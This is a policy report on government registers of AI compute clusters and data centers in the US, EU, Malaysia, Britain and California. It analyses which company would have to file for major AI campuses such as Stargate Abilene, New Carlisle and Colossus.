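The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* object to computing power as the trigger. The Center, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued that some models that take enormous amounts of computing may be harmless, while a model that takes less may perform better and be more dangerous. It wanted the Bureau to base its thresholds on performance and update them as AI changed. It noted that the AI Safety Institute,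 also part of the Commerce Department, had drafted guidelines in July 2024 for assessing models by their capabilities.

This is a reasonable criticism of the rule's threshold for training runs, which was 10^26 operations. It is much weaker against the threshold for clusters. A cluster has no performance in the Center's sense until someone trains a model on it, and the same cluster may train a harmless model one month and a dangerous one the next. Officials who want to know where dangerous models could be trained therefore have to measure the hardware. Performance is also known only after training, whereas the Bureau wanted six months' notice.

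The Center is right that better methods let companies do more with less computing, and this affects clusters. The remedy would be to lower the threshold, which the Bureau could have done because the order had directed the Department to update its technical conditions as needed. However, the notice suggests that officials were thinking of raising it. It says that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities" as the industry grows.

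The Center's other objection concerned open-source models, which volunteers in several countries may develop together without a clear owner. They would find it hard to say who owns and possesses the weights, and the paperwork might discourage people from contributing. A register of sites avoids most of this problem because each site has someone who bought the chips and someone who pays for the electricity. An open-source group that trained on a rented cluster would not have to file, though it might be listed as a tenant.

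The Center for Data Innovation did not object to the government having the information, and wrote that data on the American AI industry would help officials understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The Center's specific complaints are nearly all about models, so the case for reporting clusters is stronger than the criticism of the rule suggests.

### What became of the rule

Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is still only a proposal in AGORA's copy, dated November 15. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had instructed the Department to act. The Bureau appears never to have issued a final rule. It is unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal, but no company has to file under it.

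The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could propose the same reports again under that law if Congress, which has to renew the Act periodically, keeps it in force. The new proposal could keep only the clusters clause and drop the questions about models that drew the criticism.

### Approving foreign data centers one by one

American officials have had more leverage over data centers abroad, because those data centers need American permission to buy the chips. In October 2024 the Bureau opened its Validated End User program to them. Under the program, the Bureau approves a named buyer in advance. American exporters can then ship to that buyer under one general authorization instead of applying for a license each time (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *export license exception expanded*).

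To win approval, an operator had to undergo a review in which the Bureau could ask for detailed information about its customers, security and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government had to give assurances that the technology would be safe there. Operators also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials.

This program combined a site register with customer screening, since officials would learn about both a facility and the companies it served. It also gave operators an incentive to comply that the cluster rule lacked. An operator that hid its customers would risk losing its supply of chips, whereas the owner of an American cluster already had its chips. But the program was voluntary, so it could not produce a complete list. A foreign operator could instead apply for ordinary licenses or use chips that the United States did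 not control.

In January 2025, the Bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader system that sorted countries into three tiers. Most countries were in the middle tier and had caps on the number of chips they could import. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a provider could exceed its cap if it met strict security standards and agreed to stringent reporting. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

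In March 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported on a draft they had seen that would have replaced it. The draft's conditions depended on how many chips a foreign installation would hold.

| Chips | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A license might still be necessary, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them from joining a larger cluster |
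| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the American government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment by the buyer's country in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

The software condition for small installations would have usefully supplemented a site register, because without it an owner could keep several clusters below the threshold and connect them later. But it would have worked only if the owner could not remove the software, and the exporter would have had to keep monitoring the chips after the sale.

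The draft counted chips rather than computing speed, so an installation of 100,000 B300s would have needed fewer assurances than a slower one with 200,000 H100s.

Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described the draft rule as covering virtually all exports of AI accelerators. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips from reaching China. But he thought the license requirements were too broad and was concerned that the Trump administration would use them to bargain with allies.

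The Department withdrew the draft on March 13, eight days after the report, according to a government website posting cited in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026). The posting gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld that people in the administration probably disagreed about how to combine American dominance in AI with national security. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an administration official described the discussions as preliminary.

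In November 2026, the rule on remote access to chips removed both the approval program for data centers and the Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A smaller form of advance approval remains, because exporters do not need the new license for the United Arab Emirates if a transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

The November rule's treatment of separate buildings would be useful to anyone drafting a register. The Bureau adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This test depends on how the sites work together, so an owner could not avoid having sites counted together by choosing a connection just under 300 gigabits per second. But it is harder for an outsider to check than a cable's speed.

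The other is a regular report. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the shipments are reported. Katten says that the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The Bureau will therefore receive regular reports on chips going to American companies in five countries, but it has no such reports on the chips those companies install in the United States.

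### Malaysia's plan

Malaysia, one of those five countries, has proposed something closer to a true site register. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would write disclosure by data centers into law (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Data centers would have to report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. Johari said the government needed to know where each data center was and which operators and large cloud companies were behind it (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026).

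He gave smuggling as the reason. Some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, he said, and Malaysia wanted to be able to confirm to American officials where chips were. A register suits this purpose well because an inspector can compare the number of chips imported for a site with the number still there.

The plan as reported has no size threshold. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 were operating, so the government could reasonably ask all of them to declare their GPUs. But Johari later said that data centers would have to declare only GPUs that fall under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A site that uses only Chinese accelerators could therefore declare no chips, however large it was. This makes the plan better for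 enforcing American export rules than for finding out who can train large models.

Tom's Hardware, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, noted that the minister had not said whether operators must report GPU models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without the GPU models, Malaysia could not convert its chip counts into computing speed, and without serial numbers, an owner could replace exported chips with others. The electricity figure would be too rough to make up for this missing information.

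The ministry also had no details of the data centers' Chinese customers when Johari answered questions about them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that operators had never had to provide this information and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Colocation companies might not know who was using the computers in their buildings. Malaysia's Digital Ministry is drafting a data center bill that it expects to put before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

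### Treaties that would confine chips to declared sites

Some proposals for international agreements would go beyond reporting and allow large clusters only at sites that governments have declared and others can monitor. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set thresholds far below the American one. Two would license clusters, and another would begin monitoring at 16 H100s. The latter is a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Parties to the agreement would have to move larger clusters into declared facilities and let monitors check how they are used.

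Under the American proposal, a company that failed to report a cluster would have broken a filing rule, but could have kept the cluster once it filed. Under a treaty of this kind, an undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, so inspectors would only have to find the chips, without proving that anyone had trained a forbidden model there.

The two licensing proposals also cap a cluster's computing power, both at or below 10^20 operations per second. The American rule would have applied only to clusters above 10^20, so every cluster it covered would have been illegal under either treaty.

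The low thresholds make sense if a cheating state would split forbidden training among small sites, as Scher and Thiergart expect. A site with 5,000 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision. That is a twentieth of the American threshold but at least five times the level at which either licensing proposal would apply.

The drawback is that the treaties would cover many ordinary owners. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200s is faster than 16 H100s, so a university department or a hospital could cross the lowest threshold with one purchase. Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought, and public researchers have not traced most of these to a building. Sales records would help with chips whose buyers are known, but a state that planned to cheat could omit some chips from its first declaration, and other governments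 would need independent evidence to notice.

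## Energy registers for data centres in Europe and the United States

The European Union has had a register of data centers since September 2024, and California has passed a law to create one. Both are meant to track electricity and water use, and neither requires operators to report on AI. But they are the best evidence so far of what happens when a government requires operators to report on a large number of sites.

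### What European operators must file

The reporting duty comes from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. An operator must file if its data center has at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed IT power, meaning the combined nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment in its computer rooms. Fifty servers with eight H100s each reach that threshold.

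The trigger counts equipment already in place, so operators don't have to file for a campus under construction or a finished building that is still empty. An operator that can't determine the installed power may instead report the load that the building's power and cooling systems can support, provided it states which figure it used. In a half-empty building, that load can be much higher than the installed power.

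Filings are due by May 15 each year and cover the previous calendar year, so a site that starts up in January 2026 first appears on the register in May 2027. If the IT power changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A site that had 10 MW until the end of September and then added 100 MW would report about 35 MW, if it weights by time. Large AI sites grow in steps of this size, so the register would list their new capacity late and understate it.

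The data center's operator always does the filing, and the regulation sorts operators into three types. An enterprise operator runs a data center only for its own company's computing. A colocation operator houses its customers' servers, while a "co-hosting" operator also supplies the servers. The regulation defines colocation customers too, but does not require them to file anything.

On a campus with several data centers, the operator of each one files separately. But a single data center can also be "a group of structures", and the regulation does not explain how to tell such a group from a campus. This ambiguity matters little with a threshold of 500 kW, because nearly every building would have to register on its own, but with a threshold of 100 MW it could determine whether a campus has to register at all.

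| Subject | What the operator files |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, contact details, municipality, type, month of opening |
| Building | Total floor area, computer-room floor area, amount of spare power and cooling equipment |
| Power | Installed IT power, yearly energy use of the site and of its IT equipment, energy from backup generators, services to the grid |
| Environment | Water, waste heat, temperatures, refrigerants, renewable energy |
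| Computing | Server performance, storage capacity |
| Network | Bandwidth and data traffic, in and out |

Server performance is the only one of these facts that comes close to measuring computing speed. Operators calculate it by adding up their servers' scores on SERT, a standard benchmark. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), in which the consultancy EY and two research institutes reviewed the first round of filings, warns that this measure may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of servers built around GPUs. A hall full of these servers could therefore have a low or meaningless score.

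Colocation operators may collect their tenants' figures through an anonymous reporting system. This protects the tenants, but it means an operator can file without learning whose servers it is reporting on.

### Who sees the filings

Each member state can see the filings from its own territory, and the Commission can see all of them. Both must keep data on individual sites confidential, as commercially sensitive information. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the whole EU. Averages by size or type appear only for groups of at least three data centers.

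The largest size class in the published figures is "more than 10 MW", which would include both a 12 MW colocation building and a gigawatt AI campus. Readers therefore could not identify the largest AI sites from these figures even if every operator filed.

The directive itself is more open, requiring owners and operators to publish each site's name, owner, municipality, installed power and energy use, unless trade secrets are at stake. But the regulation treats every filing as commercially sensitive, which probably makes it easy for companies to claim that exception. Data centers that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt altogether, so a military AI site would not be on the register.

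### The first round of filings

Operators had until September 15, 2024 to file for the first time. By June 20, 2025, the consultants had data from 770 data centers, or 35 percent of the 2,199 they estimated were in the EU. In their assessment, they also estimated that 35.6 percent of the EU's data centers are in Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, a figure that is separate from the 35 percent reporting rate.

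| Country | Estimated data centers | Filed | Share | Filed with over 500 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 37 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 21 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

Germany accounts for 44 percent of the filings. Across the other 26 countries, a quarter of the estimated data centers filed. Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no filings. The consultants left out three Estonian filings because they contained ranges instead of exact numbers.

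The 35 percent is not a compliance rate, because neither number behind it counts exactly the data centers covered by the legal duty. The 770 include 101 sites known to be below 500 kW, most of them in Germany, where a national law sets the threshold at 300 kW. Other sites among the 770 did not state their power. The estimate of 2,199 relies mainly on Data Center Map, a website where companies voluntarily list their own facilities, plus information from national associations. The consultants could not determine how many of those data centers exceed 500 kW. Another listing they consulted gives Germany 529 data centers instead of 456, which would lower its share from 73 to 63 percent.

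Electricity use gives a rough second check. The average filer used about 19.8 million kilowatt-hours in 2023, so filers together used about 15 terawatt-hours (TWh). EU data centers used 68 TWh in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure in InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The years differ and the two sources may not count the same buildings, but the register seems to cover only about a fifth of the electricity. Either the sites that did not file are larger than those that did, or the EU has many more data centers than the consultants estimated. The first possibility would be more worrying for a government that cares most about the largest sites.

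Several causes of the low participation were specific to the first round of reporting. Operators struggled with the website, especially with bulk uploads, and new filings were still arriving nine months after the deadline. Ireland had trouble setting up its own system for collecting the data. Participation may well have risen since then, because two more deadlines have passed, in May 2025 and May 2026, and the European Commission issued a user manual and a guide for filers in September 2025.

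Another cause, likely to last longer, is that no member state could say how many data centers it had, so officials didn't know which owners to pursue. With a 500 kW trigger, they have to find thousands of owners, many of them ordinary companies with a server hall. A register of the few dozen largest AI sites would be easier to start, since researchers already track most of them through satellite pictures and permits.

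### Errors in the filings

The consultants tested whether the filers' figures were plausible and judged 76.8 percent of the filers reliable. One test divided each site's yearly electricity use by its installed power, which gives the number of hours the site would have to run at full power to use that much electricity. Many results were under 50 hours or over 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Nearly a third of the sites failed this test or lacked the data for it.

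Such errors inflated the average installed IT power, which was 17 MW, while the median was only 1.3 MW. If the average were right, the 770 sites would have 12 to 13 GW between them, as much as the 12 GW that InfoCom gives for all the EU's data centers in 2025. The average filer's electricity use corresponds to a constant draw of only 2.3 MW. A few operators probably entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts.

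The database had no automatic checks, so operators could submit impossible figures. The Commission plans to add warnings that appear as operators type. Similar warnings would be useful in a register of AI sites, where a filer might count superchips instead of chips by mistake. But they would not stop an operator from hiding a building by filing false figures that are consistent with each other.

Filing seems to take little time when it goes smoothly. Of the few operators who answered a survey about the website, about 40 percent needed less than two hours and about 40 percent needed more than eight. Many filed for more than five sites. At a workshop, 75 percent of the 71 people who responded called the system difficult or fairly difficult. Participants suggested dropping the questions about customers' IT equipment, which colocation operators often cannot answer and which are the closest to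 the questions an AI register would include.

### Public labels from 2027

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, dated September 21, 2026, would make part of each site's filing public for the first time. By August 15, 2027, the database would start generating an electronic label for every data center that has filed, and it would renew each label every year.

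According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the label would grade two ratios from A to G. The first, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.15 or less would get an A, and anything above 1.9 would get a G. The second compares water use with IT energy use. The label would also show the site's renewable and nuclear energy supply, whether it provides services to the grid, and whether it could supply waste heat. The nuclear figures are the main change from the draft, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026).

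Any site data not shown on the label would stay confidential. InfoCom reports that the rules do not provide for publishing a site's total electricity use, so the labels would not reveal a site's size. Operators would also stop reporting data traffic. This is a small loss for AI oversight, since traffic figures might have helped officials tell a training cluster from a site that serves millions of users.

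The labels could still help outsiders. Only sites that have filed would get one, so anyone could check whether a known AI campus is missing. Sites not yet in operation may also volunteer for a label based on projected figures, though few developers have much reason to.

The other benefit is a more accurate conversion from facility power to IT power. Researchers who work from generator permits have to guess the overhead. In the first European filings, power usage effectiveness (PUE) averaged 1.21 for sites above 10 MW and 1.43 for colocation, close to Epoch AI's ratios of 1.2 and 1.4. PUE is a yearly average, and the ratio at peak load will usually be somewhat higher, but a site's own figure would be better than an industry-wide guess.

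The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to object to the regulation but could not amend it. On November 9, Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described it as a proposal, and it is unclear whether it has entered into force since. The Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards until December 14 and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027. If the standards were binding, operators would have a reason to report better figures than they achieved, so officials would have a reason to check them.

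### Duties on tenants in Germany and size limits in Britain

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 fills one gap in the EU rules by giving tenants duties of their own. As passed, it distinguishes the company that operates a data center from companies that operate IT equipment inside one, and requires both to set up an energy or environmental management system. The data center operator must also tell each outside customer every year how much energy that customer's equipment used.

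These duties are meant to save energy and do not require tenants to disclose their chips. But a landlord that has to work out each customer's power use will have a record of it. That record would give a register of AI sites a sound basis for asking large tenants what they run.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the data center only for itself. The distinction makes sense for cyber-security, because a failure at a shared data center can harm many customers at once.

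The British thresholds are the wrong way round for AI oversight. A company could train models on more than 6,000 of its own H100s in an 8 MW hall without being covered by the rules, while a colocation company with 1 MW of web servers would be covered. Customer screening also misses the first company because it uses its own chips, so a site register that copied the British thresholds would be weakest for companies like this, where governments need it most.

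### California's AB 1577

California's governor signed AB 1577 on September 21, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its sponsor presented the bill as following the EU's reporting standards, according to Government Technology's *Lawmakers Renew Push to Track Data Center Impacts*. A California Senate committee analysis shows that an earlier version used the EU's 500 kW threshold, but the final law applies only to data centers with at least 10 MW of electrical capacity. If that capacity includes cooling and other overhead, a site with about 5,600 to 6,500 H100s would reach the threshold.

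Mondaq (2026) describes two required filings for a new data center. When a company applies for a discretionary permit to build or run one, it gives the city or county its best estimates of yearly energy use, on-site generation and noise. When the site receives power, the owner or operator files with the California Energy Commission, listing the site's name and street address, a contact, the opening date, floor areas, expected peak capacity and on-site generation. The owner or operator must update this second filing after any substantive change.

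The permit filing could give officials a year or more of warning, which the EU database does not. But the filing goes to local government, and the state agency is not notified until the power is on. A register of AI sites could fix this by having the city or county forward its copy.

After that, the site files a report every year, as do existing data centers. The report covers maximum load, installed IT capacity, total energy use, PUE, fuel burned on site and batteries, among other things, normally month by month. Monthly figures are much more useful than the EU's yearly ones for tracking AI sites, because a new building full of accelerators would appear as a jump in a particular month instead of being averaged over the year.

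California also defines more clearly who has to file. Under its law, the "owner or operator" is whoever is "responsible for overseeing daily operations for the entire data center facility", regardless of who rents space or keeps equipment there. Each site should therefore have one filer, although it may be hard to identify who runs daily operations on a campus that several companies share.

The Energy Commission will publish only anonymized totals, as in Europe, and must not reveal the energy use of a particular data center customer. The law exempts publicly owned facilities, as well as publicly funded research and national security facilities, so a state university's supercomputer would not be on the register.

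The law sets no deadline for the Energy Commission to create the filing process, so the start date is uncertain and the first yearly reports may not be filed for some time.

### The federal bills

H.R. 9183 in the House and S. 4727 in the Senate would set up a national register. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House bill would cover any facility, or connected group of facilities, that has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW and houses infrastructure for training, running or deploying AI. Operators would report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would publish the reports, except for confidential business information.

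Counting connected data centres as one site would stop a developer from avoiding registration by splitting a campus into two 30 MW halves, though which sites are listed would depend on how "connected" is defined. Letting a site qualify on either peak load or rated capacity is a good choice, since a new campus would be covered before its halls were full.

Unlike the European and Californian rules, this bill uses AI to define which data centers it covers, but that may not narrow the list much. Read literally, the bill would cover a large conventional data center with a single rack of GPUs, because the rack is infrastructure for running AI. The bill would then create a register of nearly all large data centers, which is probably the safer outcome because a campus can switch to AI later.

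If an operator failed to report, the EPA would first ask it to correct the failure. After six months, the agency could impose a penalty based on the size of the site and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no amount. Scaling the penalty with the size of the site is better than the flat $10,000 maximum behind the 2024 cluster proposal. The EPA would get no additional funding for this work.

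Neither bill had passed by late November 2026. The House bill was introduced on June 8 and went to two committees, and the Senate version followed a day later with four Democratic cosponsors. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, which improves the chances there. The 50 MW threshold may change, though, since the House voted 417 to 3 in September for a separate bill on data centers' grid costs with a 100 MW threshold. Senator Durbin's office has published a text with a 25 MW threshold, under which operators would report energy and water use to their state.

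| Scheme | Trigger | H100s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW of IT power | About 400 |
| British bill, shared data centers | 1 MW of IT load | About 800 |
| British bill, a company's own data center | 10 MW of IT load | About 7,800 |
| California | 10 MW of electrical capacity | 5,600 to 6,500 |
| Durbin text | 25 MW of peak demand | 14,000 to 16,300 |
| H.R. 9183 | Over 50 MW of peak load or capacity | 28,000 to 32,700 |

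The ranges assume that facility power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. With H100s, every site above 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision would reach all of these triggers. With newer chips, a site might not reach the federal one. At the computing power per megawatt of the third building on Google's Omaha campus, 10^20 operations per second takes about 36 MW of IT power, or 43 MW of facility power at the 1.2 ratio, so a site could pass 10^20 and stay below 50 MW.

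### Three missing facts

None of these registers records how many accelerators a site has. Officials with access to the European filings could guess which sites do AI work, because operators file both installed IT power and computer-room floor area. The median figures suggest a density of about 0.8 kW per square meter. A rack of four H100 servers draws about 41 kW, or around 10 kW per square meter if the rack and its share of the aisles take up 4 square meters. A very high density would therefore be a good reason to ask an operator about its chips, though it would not show how many H100-equivalents the site had.

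The registers do not identify the chip owner. The EU asks who owns the data center, but at a colocation site a different company owns the servers. The type of site indicates whether outside customers are likely, but not who they are. The compute user is even harder to identify, because the European and Californian filings have no field for that name and the German rules cover no one beyond the company that runs the equipment.

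Operators' tenants and those tenants' customers hold most of the missing facts, so governments would have to require those companies to answer, as well as add questions to the forms. The EU would also need to settle who may use the data. Its regulation gives the Commission access to every filing, and the Commission also oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. But the Commission collects the filings for energy policy and must keep them confidential, so it is unclear whether its AI officials could use them.

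## Who files for owned, leased and operator-run campuses

The three largest AI sites by IT power in Epoch AI's directory are Amazon's campus at New Carlisle in Indiana, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and the Stargate campus at Abilene in Texas. At all three, a company that does not own the chips uses some or all of them. Whether a register would reveal this depends on which company must file and what it must disclose about the others.

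Existing and proposed rules choose the filer in four ways:

- The cluster rule covers whoever acquires, develops or comes into possession of a large cluster, as in the American proposal of 2024.
- The daily-operations rule covers whoever oversees the daily operations of the entire facility, as in California's law.
- The power-level rule covers whoever operates a site above a certain number of kilowatts or megawatts, as in the EU database and the House bill.
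- The approval rule covers whoever holds a government approval to receive chips at a named site, as in the American program for foreign data centers that ended in November 2026.

None of these rules currently requires anyone to file for the campuses discussed below, so the question is who would have to file under each rule's wording if it applied.

### Who does what at each site

Google's Omaha campus is the simplest case because Google owns the chips and runs the site. Even there, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, only as a speculative user. Google could also use the chips for its own products or rent them to cloud customers.

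Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was an equally simple case for about 21 months. xAI converted a former Electrolux factory and had 100,000 accelerators there by early September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI. On May 6, Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of the site's computing capacity, and Epoch AI assumes this use began by June 1. SpaceXAI still owns the chips. According to the trade publication Capacity, Elon Musk said the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

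Colossus 2 has several users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. It does not list Google, which agreed on June 5 to pay SpaceX for access to about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with full payments starting in October. Robonomics's *SpaceX* places those GPUs at Colossus 2. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts covered roughly 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites. Colossus 1 has a little over 220,000, which leaves about 100,000 of Anthropic's GPUs at Colossus 2.

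A SpaceXAI subsidiary called CTC sold GPUs to the investment firm Valor Equity Partners and leased them back for use in its own data centers, according to *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026). CTC signed leases with Valor in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026.

At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Seven buildings were running by June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 18 were running by October 2026 and that 14 more will follow in 2028. Company announcements are only a rough guide to these dates. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the campus as fully operational in October 2025, when Epoch AI counted seven buildings running.

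Outsiders know less about other Amazon sites. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* covers a Mississippi campus with the same owner and chip model as New Carlisle, but lists Anthropic only as a speculative user. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers have acknowledged that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

Four companies have roles at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, the developer Lancium owns the campus, and Crusoe built eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Two other industry directories, Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* and Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus*, name Crusoe as the operator. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the chip owner, not the facility operator. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told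 investors that six of the eight buildings had been handed over to the customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around November 1.

Abilene is one of seven Stargate sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, updated in April 2026, reports that all seven will run OpenAI's workloads. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage is constructing ten buildings for Oracle's hardware and planned to hand over the first in late 2026. This is a leased campus where the tenant owns the chips. In Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building and operating the site, and SoftBank is to own the hardware.

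The roles are most divided at Lake Mariner, a former coal plant in Barker, New York. TeraWulf is developing the site and Fluidstack leases the buildings. AI XPV Platform owns the chips, which are Google TPUs, and Anthropic is the likely user, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*. The first building began operating around the end of May 2026.

SpaceXAI's cluster in Atlanta is an example of colocation. The September data that Globaia republished lists 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s there, which SpaceXAI owns and uses. The colocation company QTS appears to run the building.

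| Site | Land and buildings | Facility operator | Chip owner | Compute user | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha | Google | Google | Google | Google | September 2026 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | October 2026 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Abilene | Lancium, Crusoe | Crusoe | Oracle | OpenAI | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County | Vantage | Probably Vantage | Oracle | OpenAI (planned) | April 2026 |
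| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | TeraWulf or Fluidstack | AI XPV Platform | Probably Anthropic | August 2026 |
| Atlanta | Probably QTS | Probably QTS | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | July 2026 |

### Who would file under each rule

Each cell below gives the filer, and the word in parentheses shows whether the filing would include the compute user's name. The table assumes that a company possesses a cluster only if it holds the hardware, and that officials reviewing an approval ask who the customers are.

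| Site | Cluster rule | Daily-operations rule | Power-level rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha | Google (yes) | Google (yes) | Google (yes) | Google (yes) |
| New Carlisle | Amazon (no) | Amazon (no) | Amazon (no) | Amazon (yes) |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (no) | SpaceXAI (no) | SpaceXAI (no) | SpaceXAI (only after an update) |
| Abilene | Oracle (no) | Crusoe (no) | Crusoe, perhaps Oracle (no) | Oracle (yes) |
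| Shackelford County | Oracle (no) | Vantage (no) | Vantage, perhaps Oracle (no) | Oracle (yes) |
| Lake Mariner | AI XPV Platform and Fluidstack (no) | TeraWulf or Fluidstack (no) | TeraWulf, Fluidstack or both (no) | AI XPV Platform or Fluidstack (yes) |
| Atlanta | Nobody | QTS (no) | QTS (no) | SpaceXAI (yes) |

The cluster rule usually applies to the chip owner, which can give an accurate chip count. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's list of follow-up topics leaves out tenants, so Amazon could have covered every topic for New Carlisle without naming Anthropic.

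The cluster rule also has two gaps in who must file. SpaceXAI's Atlanta cluster has about 11,500 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the threshold even at 8-bit precision, so nobody would have to report it. And the rule covers only American companies, and SoftBank is Japanese. If SoftBank owned the Milam County chips directly, it would have no duty to report them, even though SB Energy would be running a campus of more than a gigawatt for OpenAI. SB Energy might have to file if running the site amounted to possessing the cluster, but the rule leaves that open.

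Lake Mariner shows how the cluster rule can produce two filings for the same chips. AI XPV Platform acquired them, and Fluidstack may have come into possession of them when they arrived in its leased buildings. Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to have 293,000 H100-equivalents by the end of October 2026. If both companies reported that figure, an official who added up the notices would count 586,000. The quarterly notice doesn't require a site name or address, which would help the official spot the duplicate.

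Companies that "develop" a cluster could also have to file. The Department defined a large cluster as computing hardware, so Crusoe did not develop one merely by building the halls at Abilene. But a contractor that installs and connects the racks might be developing one, and so might OpenAI if it designed the system that Oracle bought.

The daily-operations rule nearly always yields one filer per site, who is easy to find because it has staff there. The rule's weakness is that this filer is often a landlord. OpenAI's Stargate sites would appear on the register under Crusoe, Vantage, SB Energy and the developers STACK Infrastructure and Related Digital, assuming that these developers run what they build. An official who searched for OpenAI would find none of the seven sites, which together are planned to exceed 9 GW. A search for Oracle would find none either, although Oracle is to own the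 hardware at five of them.

California's legislature made this problem slightly worse when it revised its bill. An earlier version, described in the California Senate's *AB 1577*, required the data center's owner to file contact details for both the owner and the operator. The final law puts the duty on the "owner or operator", and the definition Mondaq quotes covers only whoever oversees daily operations, so the filing gives one name instead of a possible two. At Abilene, the filing would still name Crusoe as the operator, but it would omit Lancium, which the earlier version would have included if "owner" meant the landowner.

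Which company oversees daily operations can depend on a private lease. Vantage must file if it runs the power and cooling at Shackelford County, but if the lease gives that work to Oracle, only Oracle must. On a campus where the landlord runs the substation and each tenant runs its own halls, perhaps nobody oversees "the entire data center facility", and every company could claim that another has to file.

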